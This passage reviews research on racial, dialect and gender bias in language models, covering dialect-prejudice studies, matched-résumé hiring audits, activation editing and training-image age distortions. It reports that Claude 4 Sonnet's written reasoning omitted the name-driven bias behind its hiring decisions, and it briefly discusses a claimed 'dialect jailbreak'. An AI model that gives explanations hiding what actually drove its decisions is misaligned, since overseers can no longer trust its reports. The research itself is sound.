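The same method works with jobs instead of adjectives. Of 84 occupations, the models associated psychologist, professor and economist least with African American English, and jobs such as cook, soldier and guard most. Among the 65 occupations in the prestige analysis, the strength of the association explained about 19% of the variation in prestige. But the relationship was weak and not statistically significant for GPT-3.5, according to the per-model results in the preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. The researchers could not run this analysis on GPT-4. The evidence about prestige therefore comes mostly from models older than today's chatbots.

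For the verdicts, one prompt described a person accused of an unspecified crime, and another described a person who had committed first-degree murder. The only evidence was a tweet presented as the defendant's statement, although none of the tweets related to a trial.

| Model | Convictions: African American English | Convictions: standard | Death sentences: African American English | Death sentences: standard |
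|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models tested | 68.7% | 62.1% | 27.7% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4 | 49.8% | 35.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-2, largest version | 55.8% | 56.0% | 45.7% | 35.6% |
| RoBERTa, smaller version | 82.1% | 77.7% | 24.6% | 28.8% |
| T5, second-smallest version | not tested | not tested | 11.1% | 16.5% |

The gap in death sentences ran the other way in two small models, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had clear gaps on both questions.

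These percentages show how often the tweets pushed a model towards "death", not how often it would actually write the word. The researchers adjusted each word's probability for the probability the model gave it when the prompt contained no statement. Suppose that a model gives "death" 10% and "life" 90% without a statement, and 12% and 88% with a tweet as the statement. The case counts as a death sentence because the tweet made "death" more likely than before, although "life" is still far more probable.

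### Whether size or human feedback removes the gap

Larger models were better at processing African American English and had weaker overt stereotypes but stronger covert ones. Hofmann and colleagues measured stereotype strength as the average q of the 1933 adjectives minus the average q of all the others. The trend is less certain for the largest size class, which contained only GPT-3.5. Unlike the smaller models, GPT-3.5 had also been trained with human feedback.

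To isolate the effect of human feedback, the researchers compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor GPT-3, which was trained without it. Overt stereotype strength fell from 0.135 in GPT-3 to −0.119 in GPT-3.5. Covert strength went from 0.153 to 0.187, a change that could easily be due to chance. Human feedback therefore widened the gap between overt and covert bias by reducing only the overt kind. The paper's discussion describes covert prejudice as stronger in models trained with human feedback, but this comparison does not establish that.

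Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers filter out and train against overt racism because they know about it, while common human-feedback datasets contain no examples that teach equal treatment of dialects. This explanation fits the Llama 3 experiments in the previous section, where post-training suppressed explicit stereotypes but not implicit ones.

### Could the models simply dislike non-standard text?

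A model might react badly to any dialect, or to anything that looks like an error. Hofmann and colleagues tested both explanations, though only on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5. To test the first, they used an existing dataset that contains the same stories in three dialects. Stereotype strength was 0.029 for African American English, 0.015 for Appalachian English and 0.006 for Indian English. The Indian English value was not significantly different from zero.

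The researchers then corrupted tweets in standard English by randomly inserting, deleting and replacing words and letters. Stereotype strength was 0.048 for the corrupted tweets, compared with 0.097 for tweets in African American English, even though the corrupted text was harder for the models to process. An invented error, "he am going", evoked no stereotype. Real features of the dialect evoked stereotypes, with a strength of 0.069 in sentences that had at least three of them and 0.029 in sentences that had one.

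These checks show that a general bias against odd text can't explain the whole effect, but it could explain part of it, since random corruption produced half the effect. The researchers reply that some random changes, such as dropping "is" from a sentence, happen to resemble the dialect. If the logarithms are natural, a strength of 0.097 means that the dialect raised the probability of the 1933 adjectives by about 10% relative to the others.

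Formality is another possible cause, because the translations also tidied up spelling, for example by changing "cus" to "because". The unpaired tweets help test this, since white users write informally too. With those tweets, the gap in convictions shrank from 8.5 points to 2.7, but the gap in death sentences grew from 3.0 points to 8.5. Formality may therefore explain some of the gap in convictions, but it cannot easily explain the gap in death sentences. Differences in what the two groups tweeted about might explain that gap.

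### Implicit association tests

In psychology, implicit association tests measure how quickly people sort words into paired categories, on the theory that people sort faster when a pairing matches a stereotype. Versions for language models instead ask the model to match words or roles with groups. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) summarises an influential study by Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues that used such a test. Models such as GPT-4 showed little or no bias on standard explicit tests and mostly refused to agree with stereotyped statements, but the implicit test found significant bias in every category, most severely for race, followed by gender, health and religion. Larger models tended to show more implicit bias than the smallest ones.

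Association tests and dialect tests both find associations in models that pass explicit tests, but they measure different things. An association test usually names the groups, so a model could detect that it is a test of bias. A dialect test leaves them unnamed, but the text may also suggest the writer's class, education or age.

### Dialect and names in newer models

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether the dialect gap persists. In early 2026, Törnberg asked 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick, yes-or-no questions about 35 pairs of short texts. The table shows how the share of "yes" answers changed when the text was in African American English.

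| Question | Average change | Models with a change in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person hireable? | −31 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person intelligent? | −18 points | 16 of 19 |
| Does the text express anger? | +15 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9 points | 18 of 19 |

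The first two rows are the hardest to interpret. Törnberg argues that nothing in the language justifies a lower rating for professional tone, but the rating could reflect how professional most employers would find the text. That would not justify different ratings for anger or toxicity, because the messages had the same content.

A separate experiment with names gave the opposite result for hiring. Törnberg inserted different first names into otherwise identical short biographies, and all 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than those with typically white names, by 3 points on average. He suggests that developers have overcorrected for the form of discrimination that auditors check most often. An audit that used only names would miss the dialect gap.

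The dialect results come from only a few texts, and asking about each one 50 times does not make the sample more varied. Törnberg also constructed the texts by systematically adding dialect features. More features produced stronger stereotypes in the older models, so texts dense with them could exaggerate the gap. However, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites research in which artificial dialect text understated the effects of real text.

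A small replication suggests that the gap varies widely between models. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, asked three models to choose adjectives for the writers of 15 pairs of sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose "lazy" for 10 of the African American English sentences and 3 of the standard ones. When it had to choose between software engineer and janitor, it chose janitor for 14 of the African American English sentences and 8 of the standard ones. Phi-4 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, had the narrowest overall gap. Some of the paired sentences barely differed, and one of the standard versions contained "ain't".

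### Rating two texts side by side

Employers and moderators often rank people or messages, so a test that presents one text at a time may miss some of the bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, from 1 to 5. When the models rated each tweet alone, they gave the standard English versions better scores, but most gaps were small to moderate. The average gap was about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations for articulateness and below 0.2 for determination.

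When the researchers showed the models both versions together, most gaps widened, and DeepSeek-V3's average gap grew by 52%. This is probably because two tweets with the same meaning differ in little except dialect. Real applicants differ in more ways, so the increase might be smaller when a model ranks them. The effect was less consistent in other versions of Llama than in the one the researchers mainly studied.

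Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialects in the prompt often widened the gap in side-by-side ratings. They present this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' findings, but the two results are compatible because Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group, while Kondapally and colleagues attached a dialect label to text that was already in the dialect. Post-training may suppress negative statements about Black people without affecting judgements about a form of English. When tweets appeared alone, however, the label reduced the gap in two of the three models.

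Training a model to give both versions of a message the same score had mixed results. In Llama, it narrowed the gap on about half of the traits when tweets appeared alone. In side-by-side ratings, it narrowed the gap on four traits and widened it on eight.

### How models respond to people who write in dialect

A model can also treat its users differently depending on how they identify themselves or which dialect they write in. Haq and Saldías asked two open models, Qwen and Gemma, to complete sentences from Wikipedia, and signalled the user's identity either with a statement such as "I'm Black Male" or by writing the instruction in dialect. Qwen never refused. Out of about 2,200 requests of each kind, Gemma gave a non-answer, such as asking for the full prompt, 630 times when the user claimed to be Black, 116 times when the instruction was in African American English and 95 times when it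 was in standard English with no stated identity.

Most of the drop from 630 to 116 non-answers probably comes from leaving out the identity statement, because standard English without one had an even lower count. Users who said they were white or Singaporean also received many non-answers, about 420 on average. Haq and Saldías describe the drop as a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets around the model's safety training, but in this test dialect itself hardly affected whether a user got an answer. The researchers got this result with only one artificial instruction in African American English.

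Models may also change the language of people who write in dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested six open models on the beginning of a tweet and two possible continuations, one in African American English and one in standard English. When the beginning was in African American English, all six assigned a higher probability to the standard continuation. This is partly to be expected of models trained mostly on standard text. When asked to choose the better continuation, the models were influenced by the context but usually still chose the standard version after dialect. In one test set, Microsoft's Phi-4 chose the standard version 89% of the time after standard text and 61% after dialect. Google's Gemma-3 was an exception in the main test, matching the dialect 63% of the time, but it did so only 43% of the time on a separate set of tweets.

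The study also asked the models to label each tweet as positive, negative or neutral. The label differed between the two dialects for 15% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model. Some of these differences were due to instability, since two of the models often gave different labels to two African American English versions of the same tweet. The study then added a "dialect direction" to the activations, a technique similar to those in the previous section. This raised the share of continuations that matched the dialect by 18 to 24 percentage points. It also made the sentiment labels more consistent but did not remove the differences.

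### When the answer depends on the task

If post-training mainly suppresses recognisable bias, models should do better on obvious tests than on subtle ones. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), who work for the AI company Enkrypt AI, tested this in *Redirected, Not Removed*. They tested seven models on seven types of task and nine kinds of bias, including race, caste and accent, but did not use text in African American English. They conclude that models resist stereotypes on explicit tasks and reproduce them on implicit ones.

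Their figures support only part of this. On the most explicit task, choosing between members of two groups, the models refused 16% of the time and chose the stereotyped option in 98% of the remaining cases. On a more implicit task, completing sentences, they refused 10% of the time and gave stereotyped answers in 82% of the rest. Even with refusals included, the explicit task produced more stereotyped answers. On another explicit task, judging which of two scenarios was more plausible, the models chose the stereotyped scenario 54% of the time, which is close to neutral, and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it only 16% of the time. The results depend on the task, but not simply on how explicit it is.

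Some implicit tasks also treat knowledge of a stereotype as endorsement of it. In one task, models had to say which caste "was considered pure and sacred", and "Brahmin" counted as a stereotyped answer, although it also accurately describes a historical belief.

### From associations to real decisions

Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are constructed, but warn that dialect could already affect systems that screen applicants' social-media posts. Their tests show that dialect can change a model's output when the input contains almost no other information. A real application also contains qualifications and work history, which might outweigh the dialect. Many applicants write their résumés in standard English, so the risk is probably greater in informal language, such as chat messages, interview transcripts and posts reviewed by moderators.

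An unfavourable association does not necessarily lead to an unfavourable decision. The models in Törnberg's study rated people with typically Black names as less self-disciplined, by 6 points on average, but also as more hireable. When dialect signalled identity instead of a name, both ratings were lower, so the relationship between them depends on how the person's identity is signalled.

The effect of a small bias also depends on how an organisation uses the scores. Suppose writing in one of the dialects lowers an applicant's score by 0.1 on a five-point scale. If the employer interviews everyone above 3 and most applicants score near 4, the penalty changes few outcomes. The same penalty could exclude many people if the employer interviews only the top ten of several hundred similar applicants. To measure the harm, an auditor would have to run complete applications through the employer's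 own system, including its prompt and cut-off, and change only the dialect.

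## Testing language models with matched résumés

A résumé lists education, work history and skills, which the dialect tests mostly left out. Researchers can hold these fixed, change only the name, and see whether the decision changes. Economists developed this method to test employers, and researchers now compare language models against those results.

### The human baseline

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 large American companies. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, each pair with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. The researchers assigned schools, past jobs and other details at random, so on average these details favoured neither group.

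Kline and colleagues found that employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names within 30 days. After they adjusted for details such as age and region, the gap was 2.05 percentage points.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, put the same experiment's gap at 1.6 points, which they describe as adjusted for employer and occupation. That adjustment should hardly matter, because both applicants in a pair applied for the same job. Kline and colleagues report about 1.6 points for two other quantities. One is the gap for a baseline applicant, a man under 40 who lists no associate degree, clubs or pronouns. It is smaller than the overall gap partly because the gap was 1.4 points larger for women than for men. The other is the average gap across companies, estimated with a statistical model of how the gap varies between them. It is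 unclear whether Gao and colleagues used either. The 2.1-point figure is the better benchmark because it covers all the applications.

Companies varied widely around that average. The 20% of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gap between men and women was almost zero, but some companies favoured men and others women.

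### How a paired comparison works

Gao and colleagues told 14 language models to act as hiring managers. For each of 6,006 real job postings, they built four pairs of applicant profiles, 24,024 pairs in all. The two profiles in a pair were identical except for the first and last name. The researchers gave the models one profile at a time and told them to answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

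The oldest model, GPT-3.5 from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 pairs. In 953 pairs it accepted only the applicant with the white name, and in 443 only the one with the Black name. If a is the number of pairs in which it accepted both, the gap in acceptance rates is

(a + 953)/24,024 − (a + 443)/24,024 = 510/24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

Only the 1,396 discordant pairs, in which one résumé was accepted and the other rejected, determine which group has the higher acceptance rate. Each of the other pairs adds the same number of acceptances to both groups, either one or zero. These pairs still affect the size of the gap between the rates because they count toward the total.

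To check whether chance could explain the result, suppose that names have no systematic effect. Each discordant pair is then like a coin toss, and about 698 should go each way, give or take about 37. The actual figure of 953 is far outside that range. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired answers, expresses this as

(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

when chance alone would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. The four pairs for one posting are not fully independent, so Gao and colleagues also resampled whole postings. This gave a range of 1.82 to 2.43 points for the gap.

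In percentage points, the gap is about as large as the one among employers. GPT-3.5 accepted about 91% of all applicants and rejected roughly 8% of those with white names and 10% of those with Black names. A Black name therefore raised the risk of rejection by about a quarter, whereas in the experiment with employers it raised the risk of hearing nothing by about 3%.

### Newer models and the reversed gap

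Of the 13 models released from 2024 onwards, nine significantly favoured Black names and none significantly favoured white names. Seven of the nine results remained significant after a correction for testing many models. The table shows a selection of the results, where a positive gap means the model favoured white names.

| Model | Release | Share accepted | Only white name accepted | Only Black name accepted | Gap in points |
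|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 (not significant) |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | 53% | 193 | 354 | −0.67 |

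Results for sex followed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points. Of the 12 later models that Gao and colleagues tested for sex, ten favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two had no significant gap.

Most of the reversed racial gaps are small, with a median of about 0.6 points among the later models. Even when the gap is near zero, the name can make a difference to individuals. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers in 2,803 pairs (12%), but the differences went almost equally in both directions. Gemma-4-31B had a larger gap but gave different answers in only 547 pairs. Some of these differences may not be due to the name, because a model can answer identical requests differently even on the setting meant to prevent this. Gao and colleagues did not repeat identical requests to measure how often this happens.

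### Adding company details

Earlier researchers had found that a simple instruction against discrimination removed most bias from language models' hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed this with simple prompts and then made the prompts more realistic. They used real information technology résumés, changed the names, and tried four instructions against bias.

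With the simple prompts, racial gaps were about 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash selected Black applicants for interview 6 to 9 points more often than white applicants. For Mistral Small, an open model, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. The largest gap in any set-up was 12 points, and every gap favoured Black over white applicants or women over men.

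The gap stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks deleted every phrase praising diversity from Meta's description, which suggests that those phrases didn't cause it. Other changes to the prompt had effects that would have been hard to predict. When the three commercial models had to write out their reasoning before answering, the gap under Meta's description disappeared. It came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

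Removing names did not solve the problem either. Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymised résumés saying that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. The open models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges. A college can also suggest prestige or region, so this comparison alone does not prove that the models responded to race.

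### Salary estimates that favour men

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a gap in the opposite direction for sex when they asked models to estimate a salary instead of making an interview decision. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, and kept work history, education and skills the same. Five models estimated a salary for each version twice, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert trained in fairness.

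In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions. This held within every racial and ethnic group. Differences between the groups were much less consistent across models.

The male and female versions differed in names, titles and pronouns, and also in descriptors that match gender stereotypes. In one example, Mrs. Emily Walker was an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", while Mr. Ryan Allen was a "technical" professional and a "technical lead". To separate the influence of the names from that of the descriptors, Keita and colleagues took 300 résumés and also combined male names with the female descriptors and female names with the male ones. The table shows how much each influence raised the estimate for the male version in the ordinary recruiter's role.

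| Model | Name, title and pronouns | Descriptors | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

When the prompt described the recruiter as a senior expert trained in fairness, the male descriptors still raised the estimate in all four models, but the name, title and pronouns had a significant effect only in Llama.

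It is debatable whether the part due to descriptors is bias, since an employer might have good reason to pay a technical lead more than a people manager. But Keita and colleagues cite research finding that letters of recommendation describe women in warmer terms and men in more assertive ones. If people with the same record get different descriptions, a model that rewards the wording passes the difference on, much as the university did in the earlier hiring example.

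### Why the results disagree

The age of the models explains only part of the conflict between these results. GPT-3.5 favoured men in both experiments that tested it for sex bias. But GPT-4o-mini favoured women by 1.85 points when Gao and colleagues asked about interviews, and gave men salary estimates 1.0 to 1.2% higher in the main experiment by Keita and colleagues. The descriptors probably explain this difference, since GPT-4o-mini no longer gave men significantly higher estimates once the male and female versions had the same descriptors.

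DeepSeek's results suggest that the type of output also matters. In the role of an ordinary recruiter, DeepSeek estimated higher salaries for men than for women with identical descriptors, but in the interview test a DeepSeek model favoured women by 2.12 points. A salary estimate is partly a prediction of what people earn, and men earn more on average than comparable women. A model could reproduce that gap in its salary estimates and still favour women in yes-or-no decisions, especially if its developers had trained it to avoid discrimination in hiring. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the two tests may have used different versions of DeepSeek.

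Differences between prompts probably explain why the racial gaps vary so widely. Gao and colleagues gave the model a company's name, a job title and a location, but no description of the company's culture and no instruction against bias. Most of their gaps were below 1 point, far smaller than those Karvonen and Marks found with fuller prompts. The experiments also used different résumés and mostly different models, so comparing them cannot show which detail matters most. The strictness of the decision may be one factor, because a slight preference changes the outcome only for applicants close to the cut-off.

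Small studies can easily miss gaps of this size. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 résumés and found little or no effect of names. This is compatible with the larger experiment, since a gap of 0.6 points in 210 pairs would amount to about one applicant.

A name can also signal both race and sex. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by Jiafu An and colleagues in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men. An audit that pools men and women could therefore miss a penalty against Black men. Names are a narrow cue as well, since names and dialect produced opposite results for hiring in Törnberg's experiments.

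### Reasoning that leaves out race and sex

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' explanations of their decisions in the biased set-ups for mentions of race or sex, first by keyword and then with GPT-4o as a reviewer, and found none. An employer might therefore miss this kind of bias when reading a model's explanations.

In one set-up, Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length, selected Black applicants and women 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 résumés, its decision changed when only the name changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or sex. This is not very surprising, because the prompt had forbidden the use of such information. But it means that reading the reasoning would not have revealed the bias.

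Explanations like these can look convincing when read one at a time. Suppose a model rejects an applicant and cites a lack of leadership experience. If the résumé does show little leadership experience, a recruiter who reads the explanation has no reason to object. The problem appears only when someone submits the same résumé under another name and the model accepts it.

The salary experiment offers some further support. When the models acted as an ordinary recruiter, male names, titles and pronouns raised the salary estimate in three of the four. Keita and colleagues separately asked the same models for written recommendations, and there these cues had no significant effect on how many adjectives expressed warmth or assertiveness. The recommendations differed between the original male and female versions, but mostly because the models picked up the descriptors.

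### Editing the activations of a hiring model

Since instructions in the prompt were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks changed the model's activations instead. Their method resembles the removal of a gender direction from word vectors. They ran each model on artificial texts about people whose race or sex was clear, and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages, after rescaling, gave a direction u of length 1. They also calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along that direction. As the model read an application, they replaced each activation vector v with

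v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

If the average position is 3 for one group and 1 for the other, b is 2. Applicants at 3.4 and 0.8 both move to 2, and everything at right angles to the direction stays the same. The researchers made this change for race and sex together, in every layer and at every token. They chose the midpoint because setting the position to zero, as in the word-vector experiment, left some models unable to give a valid answer.

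The editing kept gaps below 2.5 points in every set-up tested, and usually below 1. It also reduced the preference for applicants from historically Black colleges, even though the race direction came from texts that did not involve colleges. This is the best evidence that the models had inferred race from the college.

This result is more useful for hiring than the word-vector results because it measures decisions, not just whether a classifier can still recover group membership. But a remaining gap of 2.5 points would still exceed the gap among human employers. The method also needs access to a model's activations, so Karvonen and Marks could apply it only to four open models, not the commercial ones. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model, but that test does not measure whether an edited model still recognises the best applicants.

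### Is a reversed gap fairer?

Gao and colleagues argue that a gap in either direction is unequal treatment. The two résumés in a pair are identical except for the names, so any systematic difference between the answers has to come from the names. Llama-3.1-8B accepted only the applicant with the Black name in 2,183 pairs and only the one with the white name in 1,460. In each of those 3,643 pairs, one applicant was denied an interview that an equally qualified applicant received. Similarly, Kline and colleagues note that an employer whose decision depends on an applicant's perceived race or sex has nominally violated the US Civil Rights Act, whatever the motive.

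The reversed gap is hard to justify as compensation for discrimination elsewhere. The earlier hiring example showed that treating groups differently can correct biased records, but that correction depended on knowing how far managers had underrated group B. The models' gaps are not based on any such estimate. They change with the model, the description of the company and whether the model writes out its reasoning. A preference at one company also does not help an applicant whom another company has rejected.

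Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training caused the reversal. On this view, GPT-3.5 reproduced a preference for white names from its training data, later post-training overrode that preference and pushed models past neutrality, and more recent methods have brought some of them closer to it. Törnberg similarly suggests that developers have overcorrected for discrimination by name. This would also explain why the gaps for race and sex tend to move together, since developers try to prevent both kinds of discrimination.

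The evidence for this is indirect. GPT-3.5 is the only model in the experiment from 2023, so the "before" half of the comparison depends entirely on it. It had also been trained with human feedback, so its gap does not show what the data alone would produce. Size may matter as well as date. Llama-3.3-70B, released four months after Llama-3.1-8B, had a racial gap of 0.16 points, compared with 3.01 for the smaller model. A direct test would give the same résumés to one model before and after post-training, as Sun and colleagues did with word associations in Llama 3.

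### What matched résumés miss

These experiments all tested general-purpose language models, and none tested a commercial ranker trained on an employer's past decisions. Such a ranker could learn the preferences of that employer's managers, and it may have had no post-training against discrimination. The reversed gap in chatbots is therefore no reason to expect such a ranker to favour Black applicants or women. Public knowledge of commercial systems comes largely from lawsuits and company records, as with Workday and Amazon.

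Changing names might not reveal anything about such a ranker. In the earlier hiring example, where the model saw only the university, swapping names would produce no discordant pairs, even though the employer would take four times as many people from group A as from group B. An auditor would have to suspect that the university mattered and change that instead.

Software that ranks résumés may behave differently from a chatbot, even when it is built on language models. Keita and colleagues cite a study by Wilson and Caliskan in which three embedding models favoured female-associated names in only 11.1% of cases. Embedding models turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can match résumés to jobs.

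The experiment with employers did pass through real hiring systems. Of the 108 companies, 83 used an application platform run by an outside firm. Racial gaps differed little between platforms, and Kline and colleagues conclude that screening algorithms are unlikely to explain the differences between companies. They report that platforms explain 0.1% of the variation, but their own figures give about 10%, so they seem to have misplaced the decimal point. Their conclusion is also limited because the experiment predates ChatGPT, companies on the same platform may use different screening tools or none, and a bias common to all the platforms would not show up as a difference between them.

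Tests with matched résumés also miss unfairness that works through qualifications. If an employer requires a certificate that few people in one group could afford, two applicants who both hold it may get equal treatment even though most of that group never qualifies. The tests don't cover tools that help write résumés either, and ChatGPT adds assumptions about age when used this way.

The decision in these experiments is simpler than in a real company. Keita and colleagues name no vacancy, budget or pool of competing applicants. Gao and colleagues give only the company, title, location and date of each posting, and Karvonen and Marks mostly leave out detailed job descriptions. In practice, a recruiter may also see the model's advice and follow it even when it is biased. The experiments can detect that a name changed a decision, but because the fictitious applicants never start work, the experiments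 cannot measure how well a model predicts job performance or whether its predictions are equally accurate for every group.

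## Comparing online images and text with census data

Swapping the name on a résumé can show that a model treats two people differently, but not where the difference came from. To look for the source, researchers compare the pictures and text that models learn from with an independent record, such as a census.

### From web pages to training data

Image generators learn from pictures paired with text. One public collection, LAION-400M, contains 400 million such pairs from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Its makers kept pictures whose captions seemed to match them and removed duplicates. The collection reflects what people put online, because nobody selected the pictures to represent a population.

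In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label about 200 million people in these pictures. The software labelled roughly 42% as men and 35% as women. Men appeared with crime-related captions 57% more often than their share of the collection would predict, and people the software classed as Middle Eastern appeared with such captions three times as often.

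The researchers then tested how far such patterns carry over to models. For about 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", they compared the share of women in the matching pictures with the share in pictures that Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, produced for the same word. Stable Diffusion's training data came from a larger collection by the same makers. The correlation was 0.80, so the skew in the data accounts for about 64% of the variation between words.

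This is good evidence that models learn associations from their data, but it doesn't measure amplification. If the people linked to three words were 40%, 50% and 60% women in the data, and 30%, 50% and 70% women in the model's output, the correlation would be perfect even though the model had doubled each gap from 50%. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions linked these words to people who were not white.

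### Why age allows a check

An association in the data may still describe the world correctly. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) addresses a long dispute about whether stereotypes are accurate. Some psychologists, including Lee Jussim, argue that many common stereotypes reflect observable differences between groups and would not otherwise have become so common. Others argue that stereotypes exaggerate differences or invent them.

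The dispute is hard to settle because many stereotypes concern traits, such as intelligence, and researchers disagree about how to measure them. Other stereotypes are value judgements with no correct answer. But anyone with a record of a person's date of birth can calculate their age.

US census figures since 2009 show no clear difference in age between working women and working men. Occupations with a higher share of women do not have younger workers either. The correlation between that share and the occupation's median age was −0.02 in 2012 and −0.05 in 2023, neither significantly different from zero. If pictures consistently show women at work as younger than men, they misrepresent the workforce.

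### Women's ages in pictures

Guilbeault and colleagues took 3,495 words for kinds of people from WordNet, a database of English. The words include occupations and general roles such as "neighbour". In August 2020 the researchers collected the top 100 Google Images results for each word, and 6,392 online workers judged the gender and age group of the faces. The researchers also added existing collections from Wikipedia, Flickr, YouTube and the film database IMDb, for a total of nearly 1.4 million images and videos.

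Women were younger than men in every collection. The table shows a selection.

| Collection | Source of the ages | How much younger women were |
|---|---|---|
| Google Images, searches by word | Judgements by online workers | 0.37 of an age group |
| Wikipedia, pictures matched to words | Judgements by online workers | 0.71 of an age group |
| Celebrities on IMDb | Dates of birth and of photographs | 6.5 years |
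| Celebrities on Wikipedia | Dates of birth and of photographs | 3.3 years |
| Celebrities in Google Images | Dates of birth and of photographs | 5.4 years |
| UTK, faces from across the web | Mainly software | 5.1 years |

The age groups have different widths, so 0.37 of a group can't be converted exactly into years. The midpoint of the 25–34 group is 8.5 years above the midpoint of the group below it and 15 years below that of the group above it, which suggests a gap of roughly three to six years. Developers use the UTK collection to train machine-learning software that analyses faces.

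The IMDb figure is the most precise, but celebrities are not representative of the general population. The data use their actual ages, so makeup and flattering photographs cannot explain the gap. The gap could arise because film and television favour younger women, or because people publish more pictures of them. The collection may accurately record who becomes famous, but it is misleading when used to train a model on what women and men in general look like.

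### How closely the census can be matched

The census figures do not break down age by both gender and occupation. Guilbeault and colleagues therefore matched 867 of their words to occupations, grouped these into five industries and compared the age gap between men and women in each. Men looked older than women in Google Images in all five industries. In the census, women were older than men in sales, services and production in every year from 2019 to 2023. In management, the gap in Google Images was larger than the census gap in any of those years.

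Such broad groups could hide a real age gap within occupations. Suppose an industry has two occupations with 100 workers each.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation 1 | 80, average age 45 | 20, average age 48 |
| Occupation 2 | 20, average age 40 | 80, average age 43 |
| Whole industry | average age 44 | average age 44 |

Women are three years younger in both occupations, yet the industry as a whole has no age gap because the occupation with more women also has older workers. Across the real workforce, Guilbeault and colleagues found no correlation between an occupation's share of women and the age of its workers, which makes this explanation less likely. It remains possible because their correlation gives small and large occupations equal weight.

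The paper's claim that the age gap is starkest in high-status, well-paid jobs has much weaker support. The tendency for men to look older than women had a correlation of 0.08 with an occupation's status as Americans rated it, 0.11 with its median earnings and 0.04 with its pay gap between men and women. Squared, these correlations mean that status explains about 0.6% of the variation, earnings 1.2% and the pay gap 0.2%. The calculations for earnings and the pay gap also count an occupation again for each year of census data, although the pictures come from a single collection. With one data point per occupation, chance could easily produce a correlation of 0.04. Status and pay may matter slightly, but they barely help predict the age gap in any particular occupation.

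### The same association in text

People can use makeup or photo filters to look younger, so Guilbeault and colleagues also examined text. They used GPT-2 Large, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and a method similar to finding the gender direction in word vectors. Fifty sentences such as "she is a girl" defined the female end of one scale, and matching sentences about men defined the other end. A second scale ran from young to old. The 3,495 words' positions on the two scales had a correlation of 0.87, and words closer to the male end tended to be closer to the old end. Eight other language models gave similar results.

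Part of this correlation may reflect rank instead of age, because a model could link men with senior jobs without linking them with older age. In the simpler models, the words that defined the old end were "adult", "senior" and "elder", and "senior" often describes a high-ranking employee. In GPT-2, the words at the old and male end of the scales included "chairman of the board" and "director of research", while "intern" and "novice" were at the young and female end.

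Most of the nine models are also much older than today's chatbots, and GPT-2 had no post-training. The researchers included GPT-4, but its interface revealed less about how it represents words. The Llama 3 experiments showed that post-training can change a model's answers while leaving associations in place, so these results do not predict what a current model would write.

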